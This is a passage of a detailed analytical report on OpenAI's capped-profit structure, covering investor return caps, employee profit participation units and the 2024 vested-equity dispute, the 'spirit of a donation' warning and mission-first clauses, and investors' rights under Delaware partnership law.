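| Only Microsoft's 2023 cap (Microsoft's total) | $92 billion | $104 billion | $118 billion | $136 billion | $156 billion |
| All of Microsoft's caps (Microsoft's total) | $92 billion | $110 billion | $132 billion | $159 billion | $191 billion |
| Every capped claim (total for all holders) | $275 billion | $330 billion | $396 billion | $475 billion | $570 billion |

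Only the first rise could have happened before OpenAI removed the caps. These sums also omit the inflation adjustment that Luciano-Adams reported, which would have raised the figures.

It is also unclear whether the 20 per cent increase applied to the whole cap or only to the part that OpenAI had not yet paid. If Microsoft had already received $30 billion of its $60 billion, the increase would be $12 billion on the whole cap but $6 billion on the unpaid half. Luciano-Adams reported that the increases would continue "until the target was met", so they would have stopped once an investor had been paid in full. That fits either reading, though it makes the rule sound like interest on an unpaid balance. The difference would have mattered only after OpenAI began paying investors.

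With fixed caps, delaying distributions could benefit the charity, but with caps growing at 20 per cent a year, delay could easily hurt it. If OpenAI had $400 billion to distribute and every capped claim grew at that rate, paying at once would give the capped partners $275 billion and the charity the remaining $125 billion. The charity would get $70 billion after one annual rise, $4 billion after two, and nothing after three. To keep the charity's share at $125 billion through the first rise, OpenAI would need to increase the $400 billion by about 14 per cent.

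There is a reasonable case for letting the cap grow at some rate, because a fixed cap left investors exposed to a delay that they had no power to end. An investor who receives six times its money after ten years has earned nearly 20 per cent a year, but only about 6 per cent if the board makes it wait thirty years. Even so, 20 per cent a year is a generous rate for the cap to grow. If an investor's claim gained value more slowly than that, it would fall further below the cap every year, and the cap would never limit the investor's return.

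### The $261 billion ahead of the nonprofit

Musk's lawyers said that under the 2023 terms, outside investors had to receive $261 billion before the nonprofit got more than 2 per cent of profits. Two other figures roughly support that amount. Schizer's total is $275 billion, including the charity's own $6.08 billion, and a witness who testified on OpenAI's behalf put the profit cap "north of $250 billion". Without the charity's stake, Schizer's total is still about $8 billion higher than the lawyers' figure, perhaps because Schizer and the lawyers counted different groups of holders.

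The 2 per cent is almost certainly the charity's own capped stake, since $6.08 billion is 2.2 per cent of $275 billion. This suggests the charity would have collected on that stake alongside the investors, receiving about $2 of every $100 OpenAI distributed.

The judge gave the figure of "north of $250 billion" in her account of 2019, but it probably describes the position after 2023. The first-round investors in the exhibit put in $133 million, which comes to $13.3 billion at 100x. The charity's stake and Microsoft's first $20 billion bring the total to about $39 billion. Most of the $250 billion must have come later, unless employees held more than $200 billion of capped claims in 2019 or OpenAI had set an overall limit in advance.

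A large part of the $261 billion is also unexplained. Microsoft's $92 billion and the first round's $13.3 billion leave about $156 billion for other holders. If these were all later investors with 6x caps, they would have had to invest $26 billion, twice as much as Microsoft, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had raised that much from anyone else by early 2023. Either the lawyers counted employees among the "outside investors", or some holders had much higher multiples than Microsoft. The second possibility would weaken the claim that caps fell, which rests almost entirely on one investor.

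The two sides at the trial disagreed about whether the charity had got a fair deal. Schizer pointed out that Microsoft's $92 billion was about 15 times the charity's $6.08 billion, and asked whether Microsoft's contribution had been worth 15 times as much. OpenAI called John Coates, a Harvard Law School professor, to answer him. According to Local News Matters, Coates testified that Schizer was repeatedly wrong, denied that the Microsoft deals had treated the charity unfairly, and said that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis to support them.

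Schizer's comparison is weaker than it sounds. Microsoft had put in more than 200 times as much as the charity, at the charity's own valuation of $60.8 million, so the charity was getting a far better multiple, and it would also receive the whole residual. A better objection is that the $60.8 million may have been too low. By the judge's account, OpenAI moved substantially all of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed, along with all its employees, into the for-profit business. OpenAI relied on an independent valuation, but with a 100x cap, every $10 million left out of that valuation would have reduced the charity's capped stake by $1 billion.

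## What did employees get in their profit participation units?

Employees' profit participation units (PPUs) were claims on a share of OpenAI's future profits, with a cap that was reportedly 10 times the units' value when employees received them. PPUs made some employees very rich while OpenAI was still losing money, because outside investors were willing to buy them. But employees could sell only when OpenAI let them, and until May 2024 OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing staff with the loss of units they had already earned.

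### How a PPU differed from a share

Start-ups normally pay staff partly in shares or options to buy shares. OpenAI's business was a partnership and later an LLC, and such businesses often grant profits interests instead. A profits interest entitles its holder to a share of the profits and growth that come after the grant, sometimes only above a set threshold. Raines, in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, described PPUs as functionally similar to profits interests. The most unusual feature of PPUs was their cap.

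| | Ordinary share | Stock option | Profits interest | PPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder has | Part of a company | A right to buy a share later at a fixed price | A share of later profits and growth | A share of OpenAI's later profits |
| Cost to an employee | Often nothing | The fixed price | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| When it pays | On a dividend or sale | On selling the share for more than the fixed price | On a distribution or sale | On a distribution or a sale that OpenAI approves |
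| Ceiling | None | None | Usually none | Reportedly 10 times its value at grant |
| Vote | Usually | None before purchase | Usually none | No say in management |

Raines argued that PPUs have no intrinsic value if a company never makes a profit, whereas shares in an unprofitable start-up can still pay off through a takeover or a stock market listing. Uber, for example, listed its shares before it had made a profit. Raines's argument slightly overstates the difference, since buyers of Uber's shares were also betting on later profits, and anyone who bought all of OpenAI would presumably have had to pay the PPU holders too. A bigger disadvantage of PPUs was that OpenAI could become profitable and still choose never to distribute anything.

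According to an exit letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to an employee, employees held their units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, not directly in OpenAI. These units corresponded to units in Aestas, LLC, whose money apparently came from OpenAI Global, the company that took outside investment. The letter also gives Aestas LP and OpenAI Holdings, LP as earlier names for Aestas, LLC.

### The 10x cap

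The 10x figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data. In its example, a candidate receives PPUs worth $2 million and can make at most $20 million from them.

OpenAI itself does not seem to have published the 10x cap. Levels.fyi wrote in 2023 that the cap was "currently" 10x, which is decent evidence about offers made around then but weak evidence about 2019. Stein-Perlman had worked out how the investors' caps operated, but wrote in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* that employee equity was still unclear.

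An investor's cap is a multiple of the cash it invested, but employees paid nothing for their PPUs, so their cap needed a different starting value. According to the Levels.fyi guide that Raines quoted, OpenAI valued new grants at the price investors had most recently paid for employees' units. If that price was $50, a $2 million grant would be 40,000 units, each capped at $500. If the price later rose to $200, a new $2 million grant would be 10,000 units, each capped at $2,000. Both employees could make up to $20 million, but the earlier one would reach that limit at a much lower price per unit.

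This cap was far more likely to matter than the 100x cap on the first investors. In early 2023 investors were buying employees' units at a price that valued OpenAI at about $27 billion. Ignoring dilution, units granted at that price would reach a 10x cap at a valuation of $270 billion. By the time lawyers questioned Altman in 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, as Heath reported. Someone hired in early 2023 with a 10x cap had probably reached it within about two and a half years.

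A cap this low could also affect how employees behaved. Like investors close to their caps, employees near theirs had more reason to cash out soon than to care about OpenAI's later value. They also had little to gain from putting profit ahead of the mission, which was presumably part of the reason for capping their returns. But this applied only once they were near the cap. A new employee with a $2 million grant could still make another $18 million if the price rose.

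### Selling units before there were profits

Without distributions, employees could get cash for their PPUs only by selling them, which in practice meant relying on tender offers. Raines cited a report that OpenAI might lose as much as $5 billion in 2024, so distributions were unlikely to begin soon.

The April 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC let its manager, OpenAI GP, decide when to hold a tender offer, who could take part, and how many units employees could sell and at what price. OpenAI considered using its choice of buyers to hold back its rivals. In October 2022, according to messages in Heath's selection of evidence, Brockman planned to ask Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, whether he would join a tender on the condition that he not invest in competitors.

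Brockman was probably talking about the sale at the $27 billion valuation that The Information reported a few months later. OpenAI had begun arranging it the previous autumn, alongside its talks with Microsoft. Some of the company's employees, who then numbered about 400, were able to cash out. The report did not give the size of the sale.

Current and former employees could sell units to SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, in December 2024. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* that SoftBank offered $210 a unit, in line with OpenAI's $157 billion valuation that October. About 400 people were eligible, and each could sell up to $10 million of vested units. Together they had $2 billion of units to sell, an average of $5 million each, but SoftBank would buy only $1.6 billion. Goldman's source called the units restricted stock units, the usual name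 for shares that a company promises its staff, although OpenAI had not yet replaced its capped interests with ordinary shares.

Current employees had priority in the December sale, although OpenAI had told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would participate equally. All current employees could sell up to $10 million, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million. The terms were still better for former employees than before, when OpenAI had made it harder for them to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. Even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left to found OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, seemed to qualify under the looser rules.

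Employees could sell only units that OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier. Levels.fyi had described a two-year lock in 2023, so this rule apparently stayed the same. The public pages of the Aestas agreement require only that units be fully vested and leave the other conditions to the manager, so OpenAI may have set the two-year rule separately for each sale.

### Did the founders have a higher cap?

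No public document seems to give the founders' cap, but there are good reasons to think it was higher than 10x. In November 2023, just after the board fired Altman, Microsoft was discussing hiring him and most of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, calculated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested stake. Heath, who reported texts about the discussions, concluded that Sutskever was probably the largest individual holder.

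With a 10x cap, units worth $4 billion must have been worth at least $400 million when OpenAI granted them. This would be 40 per cent of the $1 billion at which investors valued the whole partnership in the first round. Sutskever may have received some units later, at higher valuations, but $400 million would still be an extraordinary amount to grant one person. With the first investors' 100x cap, the starting value could have been as low as $40 million, or 4 per cent of the partnership, which is much more plausible for a co-founder. Lightcap may also have simply multiplied Sutskever's units by the latest price and ignored the cap, since he was making a quick estimate in the middle of a crisis.

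The price in the SoftBank sale suggests that early employees had a higher cap too. Under a 10x cap, a unit worth less than $21 at grant could never return the $210 that SoftBank paid. But OpenAI's valuation had risen 157-fold since the first round, so the earliest units were worth less than $21 at grant unless new interests had since diluted them by a factor of about 16. Goldman mentions no lower price for older units, and Levels.fyi wrote that all PPUs had the same value. OpenAI may have granted early staff a higher multiple and lowered it over time, as it did for investors. This would also help explain who held the roughly $156 billion of capped claims that Microsoft and the first-round investors do not account for.

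Brockman's fortune is larger than Sutskever's but less useful as evidence of the cap on employees' units. In September 2026 Forbes put it at $25.5 billion. Most of this came from a stake of just under 3 per cent in OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026). A stake subject to a 10x cap from 2019 could not have become worth that much unless it had started at more than twice the value of the whole partnership. But by 2026 Brockman held ordinary shares with no cap, so the figure doesn't show what his cap had been. Altman held no direct equity.

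Sutskever's holding seems to have grown much more slowly. Huxiu put Brockman's fortune at more than three times the value of Sutskever's OpenAI shares, so Sutskever's shares were worth less than $8.5 billion. Their value had at most roughly doubled since November 2023, while OpenAI's valuation had risen from around $90 billion to $852 billion. Sutskever may have sold some of his units, and later investors certainly diluted the rest. A cap could also have reduced the number of shares he received for his units, but there is no direct evidence of this.

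### What the Aestas agreement allowed

Under the April 2023 agreement, employees earned their units over four years, through vesting. A quarter vested on the first anniversary of the grant, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Measured at the units' original value, an employee with a $2 million grant would keep nothing after leaving at 11 months, $500,000 after leaving at exactly a year, and $1.25 million after leaving at 30 months. OpenAI could agree different terms with individual employees.

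When an employee left, their unvested units were cancelled, and the unvested profits already credited to them went to the remaining members. Neither OpenAI nor the charity received those profits directly.

Employees could not transfer any part of their interest, even indirectly, without the company's consent. OpenAI had some ordinary legal reasons for this. It wanted to keep Aestas below 2,000 holders, because reaching that number could have forced Aestas to register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It also had to avoid anything resembling a public market in the units, because American tax law generally treats a publicly traded partnership as a corporation. These reasons justify checking each transfer, but they do not explain why OpenAI needed complete freedom to refuse one.

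OpenAI could treat employees who left as "assignees", who could still receive distributions but had no vote and no right to see the accounts. Once a year, an assignee could pay an independent accounting firm to check whether OpenAI had made all the distributions it owed. The firm could tell the assignee the answer but not show them the financial statements.

OpenAI also had the right to buy out an assignee at any time, in cash, at fair market value. Suppose a former employee's vested units were originally worth $2 million and were now worth $6 million. OpenAI could take back the units for $6 million, and the former employee would lose both the choice of when to sell and the chance to earn another $14 million under a 10x cap. Former employees had no right to make OpenAI buy their units. The public pages don't define fair market value, which is hard to measure when the only buyers come through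 sales that OpenAI arranges.

Two other clauses let OpenAI cancel vested units and pay nothing. One applied to people who refused to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue over anything that had already happened. The other covered several kinds of removal, including removal for misconduct ("Cause") and removal because OpenAI decided in good faith that someone's continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests. This last ground makes the clause broad, because OpenAI did not have to prove misconduct to use it.

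| What happened after an employee left | Unvested units | Vested units |
|---|---|---|
| The employee signed the release within 60 days | Lost | Kept, though OpenAI could buy them at fair market value |
| The employee did not sign within 60 days | Lost | Lost |
| OpenAI removed the employee for Cause or as materially adverse to its interests | Lost | Lost, if OpenAI chose |

If an employee died, the estate had to sign the release to keep the units. An employee who missed the deadline also had to return any distributions received since leaving. The agreement put some limits on the release, which could not, for example, waive claims about things OpenAI did after the employee left.

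### The release and the 2024 dispute

The agreement required only a release of claims, but it let OpenAI decide what form of release was acceptable. The release OpenAI used in 2024 also barred former employees, with no end date, from making disparaging statements reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. They had to keep the terms secret from almost everyone except family, lawyers and financial advisers. If OpenAI established a breach, it could recover the units, so a former employee who had signed could still lose them by later criticising the company.

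The document preserved some legal rights, including the right to give information to government agencies. But in return for signing it, the employee got only the units that had already vested. OpenAI's contracts let employees keep those units only if they signed, although most people would assume that vested equity was already theirs.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led a safety team, left OpenAI on 14 May 2024. Three days later, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that former employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign the exit agreement or violated it. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, she wrote that the agreement barred them from criticizing OpenAI for life.

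The next day Altman replied on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said OpenAI had never enforced the provision and he had not known about it. On 22 May Vox published documents that made his denial harder to accept. Business Insider reported that they included the April 2023 Aestas agreement with Altman's signature. In the same article, the employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

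Altman may have signed the contract without reading the clause, which is on page 51 of a dense document. The evidence against Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, is stronger because he had signed the exit letter, which is short and tells employees plainly that they must sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. In a message to staff, leaked to Vox and quoted by the blogger Hasnain, Kwon wrote that his team had caught the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was "on me".

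Kwon also acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019, four years before the public text of the Aestas agreement. The threat to vested units is therefore one of the few detailed employee terms that can be traced to the capped-profit company's first year.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It told Bloomberg that it would remove the non-disparagement language from those papers (*OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). It also released former employees from their existing non-disparagement obligations, unless the obligation was mutual. Kwon apologised for the distress this had caused.

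There seems to be no public example of OpenAI cancelling someone's vested units, so its claim that it never did may well be true. But the threat alone could have kept people quiet, especially when their units were worth millions. The message of 23 May also did not mention OpenAI's right to buy out former employees or its control over who could join a tender offer. OpenAI changed its policy on tender offers the following month, but it is not clear whether it ever amended the Aestas agreement itself.

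### From units to shares

PPUs ended on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI recapitalised and replaced its capped interests with ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI and Microsoft listed employees among the new company's owners in a joint statement quoted in Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring*.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rate at which units became shares, though the rate could have greatly affected what employees received. A unit near its cap had little room left to grow, so if shares were allocated strictly by value, its holder would have received fewer shares than the holder of a new unit. If OpenAI instead exchanged every unit for the same number of shares, employees with low caps gained the most, at the expense of the other owners.

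OpenAI has since stopped making new staff wait a year before their equity starts to vest, according to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025). Employees still rely on organised sales to get cash, because the shares are not yet listed. Webrazzi's *OpenAI, çalışanların elindeki 7 milyar dolarlık hisseyi satın aldı* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had bought $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion.

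## What did the donation warning and the mission-first clauses say?

The donation warning advised investors to think of their investment as a donation, because they might lose all of it and because nobody could know what role money would have after AGI. The mission-first clauses gave OpenAI the power to put its mission ahead of profit, reinvest everything it earned and never pay investors anything. OpenAI had drafted both by August 2018, more than four years before it formed OpenAI Global, whose operating agreement people usually quote for the donation wording.

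### The donation warning

The earliest public version of the donation warning is in the four-page term sheet from August 2018, which Lopatto and Robertson (2026) quote in *Law*, The Verge's running coverage of the trial. In a large purple box at the top, titled "Important warning", OpenAI called the partnership a "high-risk investment" and warned investors that they could lose what they put in and see no return. It advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

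The warning about losses is normal for a risky private investment, but the advice to think like a donor is unusual. Legally, an investment in OpenAI LP was clearly not a donation. A donor gives up money permanently, while a first-round investor kept a claim to as much as 100 times its money. OpenAI (2025) itself, in asking the court to reject Musk's claims without a trial, cited the rule that a payment generally can't be a charitable contribution if the payer expects a substantial benefit in return. The phrase "in the spirit of" let OpenAI ask investors to have a donor's expectations without calling the investment a donation or offering a tax deduction.

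The remark about money after AGI is the strangest part of the warning, but it makes more sense given how much wealth OpenAI's leaders thought AGI might create. In 2025, legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees wrote an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. The letter, *Not for Private Gain*, collects several statements by OpenAI's leaders about this wealth. It quotes Altman speculating in 2020 that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone starting from here could ever reach. He added that one group of investors should not have it.

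Investors would lose their money if OpenAI failed, and might earn an ordinary return if it built useful products but not AGI. They were most likely to reach the 100x cap if it did build AGI, but money might matter least in that case, so their returns could be worth less than they had expected. If AGI made most goods so abundant that everyone could have them, a billion dollars might not buy much that other people lacked. Governments might also respond to AGI by changing who can own what.

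Altman seems to have applied this reasoning to himself. In the email with the term sheet, he wrote that he currently planned to take no equity but might want some if OpenAI was going to build "something valuable" that wasn't AGI, as you would expect if he believed equity would matter more in a world without AGI.

### Putting the mission before profit

In the term sheet, OpenAI wrote that its duty to its principles and mission "takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". This let its managers turn down profitable business for the sake of the mission. If they thought a product worth $500 million a year was unsafe, for instance, they could hold it back, and investors would have agreed in advance to bear the cost. The clause mattered only when profit and the mission conflicted, so it did not forbid profit or require OpenAI to prefer the less profitable of two equally good options.

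OpenAI also wrote that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. This clause is broader than the one giving the mission precedence, because it applies even when profit and the mission don't conflict. OpenAI could stay unprofitable because it preferred research to sales, or because it was bad at sales. Taken literally, the clause makes the precedence clause almost redundant, since the mission cannot override an obligation that does not exist. The drafters probably included both in case someone later argued that OpenAI owed investors an effort to make money.

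The donation warning matched OpenAI's plans. In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would focus exclusively on new AI technologies instead of commercial products, and hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". The term sheet did include a summary of planned revenue and of how OpenAI might commercialise its technology, but an investor who took the announcement seriously would have expected to wait a long time for a return.

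Even if OpenAI became profitable, it could reinvest "any or all" of its cash in research and development and related expenses. If it had $3 billion left after its other costs, it could spend all of it on computers and researchers, and do the same every year. This clause covered only research, development and related expenses, so it did not by itself let OpenAI give the $3 billion to the charity for an unrelated cause while investors waited. OpenAI might have tried to justify such a gift under the clause that put the mission first, but that would have been a more aggressive use of its powers.

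Under the term sheet, the fiduciary duties of the charity's directors would "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. The directors therefore had to base decisions about paying investors on what was best for the charity and its mission. They could consider the investors' interests only when doing so served the charity's purposes, for example because OpenAI might need to raise more money from them.

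OpenAI described the duty a little differently in 2019, when it wrote that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. "Primary" allows for lesser duties to investors, while "exclusively" does not. The two statements don't strictly contradict, because "exclusively" describes the duty of the charity's directors and "primary" describes the partnership's. OpenAI may also have been less careful in a blog post than in a term sheet.

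### Could the board cancel investors' stakes?

According to the 2019 announcement, every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Altman later made a stronger claim in a draft reply to Musk, who had complained to him in October 2022 about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation. Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety", and sent the draft to Shivon Zilis to check. OpenAI published the draft in 2024. The phrase does not appear in the message to Musk as The Verge quotes it, so Altman apparently removed it before sending.

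No public clause explicitly gives the board this power. The Aestas agreement let OpenAI cancel individual employees' units in certain circumstances, a much narrower power than cancelling everyone's stake for safety reasons. Altman may have been describing a clause in the unpublished partnership agreement. He could also have meant that the board was free to withhold payouts forever, which would make the stakes worthless without formally cancelling them. Still, he was writing privately to someone who knew the company well, so the draft is decent evidence that he thought the board could make investors' stakes worthless if it had to.

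### Who could vote on payouts

Under the conflict rule, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors or employees.

With eight directors, as in March 2019, at most three could have a stake, and the other five or more would decide on payouts. Those directors had nothing to gain from a payout, so they could easily decide that the money would do more good in research.

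But the rule was only about ownership, so Altman, who had no equity, could apparently vote on payouts even though he was the partnership's chief executive. Chan Loui, the nonprofit law specialist, points out that OpenAI defined an "independent" director narrowly, as one without equity in the for-profit business. A chief executive without equity would not profit directly from a payout, but he has other reasons to keep investors happy, especially if he will soon ask them for more money.

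OpenAI also did not say in its announcement whether indirect stakes counted. Among the directors, Hoffman had invested through his charitable foundation, Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, and Brockman and Sutskever received large stakes as founders. If a foundation's investment and a spouse's units had counted, as many as four of the eight directors would have had a stake, which is half the board rather than a minority. OpenAI presumably counted only what directors held themselves, which would be a defensible rule but a weaker one than the announcement suggests.

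### Merging with a competitor

The most unusual term for investors was that OpenAI was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" even if investors received nothing. A company's owners normally expect the buyer to pay them in a merger. OpenAI could in principle give its researchers, computers and technology to another laboratory, leaving investors with claims on a partnership that no longer had them. The aim was to avoid a race to build AGI in which nobody had time to make it safe.

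OpenAI presented this as a policy from its Charter, but the Charter's wording is different. In the passage that *Not for Private Gain* quotes, OpenAI commits to give up competing with another project and help it instead, if that project is about to reach AGI ahead of OpenAI, shares its values and takes safety seriously. The passage doesn't mention a merger or investors, and OpenAI had no investors when it wrote the Charter. The 2019 version is weaker in that OpenAI was only "willing" to merge, whereas it had committed itself to assisting, but stronger in that OpenAI told investors their money would not prevent a merger.

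The partnership agreement may not have had a separate merger clause, and it may not have needed one. If investors had agreed that the Charter always came first, they had also accepted its promise to help a competitor. The board would still have had to decide whether the competitor shared OpenAI's values and was close to AGI, and reasonable directors could disagree about both for a long time. In practice, the provision allowed the board to merge at the investors' expense, but it would have been hard to show that the board was ever required to.

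### How the wording changed

OpenAI reused most of its 2018 wording for years. OpenAI Global's agreement has the same donation warning, including the asterisks around each line, with "OpenAI Global, LLC" in place of "OpenAI LP". OpenAI therefore had the warning from the start of the capped-profit structure, rather than adding it later for Microsoft or in response to ChatGPT.

| | Term sheet (August 2018) | Announcement, main text (March 2019) | OpenAI Global agreement (2023) | Aestas agreement, cover (April 2023) |
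|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Prospective investors | The public | Outside investors | Employees |
| "In the spirit of a donation" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mission before profit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No obligation to make a profit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom to reinvest | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, including OpenAI Global's cash |
| Fiduciary duties | Directors owe theirs only to the charity | The partnership's "primary" duty is to the Charter | Not in the opening notice | Not in the opening notice |

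In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI included a picture of one of the "big purple boxes" and wrote that its investor and employee paperwork started with boxes like it. The caption explains who the "general partner" and "limited partners" were, so the box must have used both terms. The 2023 agreements refer to the "Company" and its "Members" instead, as you would expect if OpenAI had updated the same notice when it changed from a partnership to LLCs.

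The Aestas, LLC agreement leaves out the donation warning, probably because the agreement was for employees, who had no investment to lose or to think of as a gift. Its reinvestment clause is broader than the 2018 version, covering OpenAI Global's cash as well as Aestas's own. This change was sensible because OpenAI Global held most of the money.

Both 2023 notices refer to Section 6.4 for more details, but that section is not among the public pages of the Aestas agreement. It may contain the rule about directors' duties, which was in the 2018 term sheet but not in either notice.

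### Was OpenAI serious about the warning?

Chan Loui and the open letter *Not for Private Gain* both read the terms as sincere. Chan Loui writes that OpenAI made its structure "crystal clear to investors", and treats the donation wording as evidence that the charity's purpose was meant to control the business. *Not for Private Gain* doesn't discuss the donation warning, but presents the mission-first terms as OpenAI's attempt to protect itself from future temptation. It quotes Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress that the charity's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". The signatories wanted to stop the restructuring, so they had an interest in reading the terms as strongly as possible. But Altman's testimony supports their reading, and he gave it more than four years after the announcement, when the company was already very valuable.

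Altman also described the purple box in an email about the draft terms, which Zilis forwarded to Musk. He wrote that OpenAI had arranged things so that "all investors are clear they should never expect a profit". This was stronger than the wording in the box, where OpenAI warned investors that they might not see a return. Altman had a reason to exaggerate, because Musk had accused his co-founders a year earlier of using his donations as free funding for a start-up, and Altman now had to show him a for-profit company. Musk testified that he had assumed Altman meant what he said, but admitted he hadn't read the whole term sheet.

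Birchall was not convinced. Lopatto (2026) quotes more of the email in which Birchall called the terms "plain vanilla". He told Zilis it would be hard to push a story that did not involve "investors being very focused on ROI", or return on investment, and doubted that this fitted with a "noble cause for humanity". He also asked whether Altman had offered Musk a board seat. Birchall wrote this privately on the day the term sheet arrived, years before the lawsuit, so it is probably an honest first impression, but a quick one. If he thought ordinary investors agree to put a charity's mission ahead of their returns, he was wrong.

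Altman and Birchall were partly talking about different things. Altman was describing what investors were entitled to expect, while Birchall was predicting what they would want. Both could be right, since people can invest mainly for profit even when the contract gives them no right to one.

There is good evidence that the prospect of a return mattered. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people OpenAI was talking to had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments". OpenAI received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, according to its 2025 motion. The first-round investors named in the trial exhibit put in almost the same amount, $133 million, in that one round. Anyone who only wanted to make a gift could have given the money to the charity, which didn't require a partnership.

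Some of the first investors seem to have had motives besides money. Hoffman invested through a charitable foundation, so any profit would have gone back to charity, and for him the comparison with a donation was almost literally true. Vinod Khosla told Fortune that his investment was partly an ideological bet on democratising AI and partly a geopolitical hedge. He said this after the investment had done very well, when noble motives are easier to remember, but in 2019 he had also told his own fund's investors how foolhardy it looked. The University of Michigan seems more likely to have treated its $20 million as an ordinary, if very risky, investment.

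A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI wanted to protect itself from lawsuits. An investor who has signed a document with such a blunt warning at the top would struggle to argue later that OpenAI had promised a profit. The layout of the Aestas agreement fits this explanation, since OpenAI put the mission notice directly above standard legal notices that no regulator has approved the interests and that holders can't freely sell them. Legal caution explains the lines about high risk and lost capital, but not the rest. A lawyer can warn investors that they could lose their money without raising doubts about the future of money itself. Companies also usually disclose risks in dull language on a later page, whereas OpenAI put this warning in a purple box at the top.

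OpenAI also cared about how it looked. In the same January 2018 email, Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and wrote that its fiduciary duty should be to humanity. He thought OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit to keep that high ground. Seven months later it was preparing to take investors' money, and a notice comparing that money to a donation would have helped it keep some of the same appeal. The notice could still have been sincere, since Brockman seems to have believed both that OpenAI should serve humanity and that being seen to do so was useful.

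OpenAI was probably serious when it wrote the warning in 2018. It had no products, its founders thought AGI might be only years away, and the chief executive was turning down equity for reasons that match the wording. The warning was also useful to its lawyers and good for its reputation. The case for calling it a gesture is much stronger by 2023, when OpenAI kept the same words in the agreement for a company in which Microsoft was investing $10 billion. A return cap that would grow every year is hard to reconcile with the spirit of a donation.

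In its April 2025 answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that the partnership was "bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission". In its motion six months later, it also wrote that it had created the partnership to give investors the "opportunity to make a return on their investment".

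## What could an investor have enforced in court?

An investor could probably have enforced its place in the order of payment, and perhaps the size of its cap. It almost certainly couldn't have forced the board to pay anything out, and it would have struggled to stop a merger that the board honestly thought would serve the mission. Delaware law lets partners waive most of the protections that a company's shareholders normally have, and the terms OpenAI showed investors in 2018 and 2019 suggest that they waived many of them.

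### What Delaware law gives a limited partner

A general partner normally owes fiduciary duties to the partnership and its limited partners. Under section 17-1101 of Delaware's limited partnership act, the partners can expand, restrict or eliminate those duties in their agreement, but they can't eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a minimum promise that courts read into every contract. The partners can also agree that nobody will be liable for breaking the agreement, except for a bad-faith violation of the implied covenant. LegalFix's *§ 17-1101 Construction and application of chapter and partnership agreement* (2019) gives the section's wording for the year OpenAI announced the partnership.

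How far OpenAI used this freedom is only partly clear. Under its term sheet, the charity's directors owed duties only to the charity. Without that clause, they might also have owed duties directly to the partnership, because Delaware courts have held since a 1991 case, *In re USACafes*, that the people who control a general partner can owe such duties. The clause did not cover the general partner itself, OpenAI GP, which kept its ordinary duties to investors unless the partnership agreement removed them. The agreement probably did, since it would be odd to protect the directors and leave the company they controlled exposed. Even if some duties survived, section 17-1101 protects a general partner that relies in good faith on the agreement, unless the agreement provides otherwise.

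A limited partner has a right to payments during the partnership's life only to the extent that the partnership agreement creates one, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 17-601 — Interim distributions* (2026), a legal database's copy of the statute. Once a payment falls due, the partner becomes a creditor for that sum, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 17-606 — Right to distribution* (2026). If OpenAI had declared a $50 million distribution to an investor and then decided not to pay it, the investor could have sued for the money as a bank sues for an overdue loan, unless the partnership agreement had removed this protection.

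Investors also have a right to information under section 17-305 of the Delaware Code's *Chapter 17. Limited Partnerships, Subchapter III. Limited Partners*. A limited partner can demand financial information, tax returns, a list of partners with their contributions, and a copy of the partnership agreement with every amendment. OpenAI's first investors can therefore presumably read its partnership agreement, which isn't public. The general partner may withhold trade secrets and any other information it believes in good faith could damage the business if disclosed. At an AI laboratory, that exception could cover most of what an investor worried about safety would want to see.

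The agreement can restrict these information rights further. In the 2023 Aestas agreement, for example, OpenAI gave former employees no right to see the accounts.

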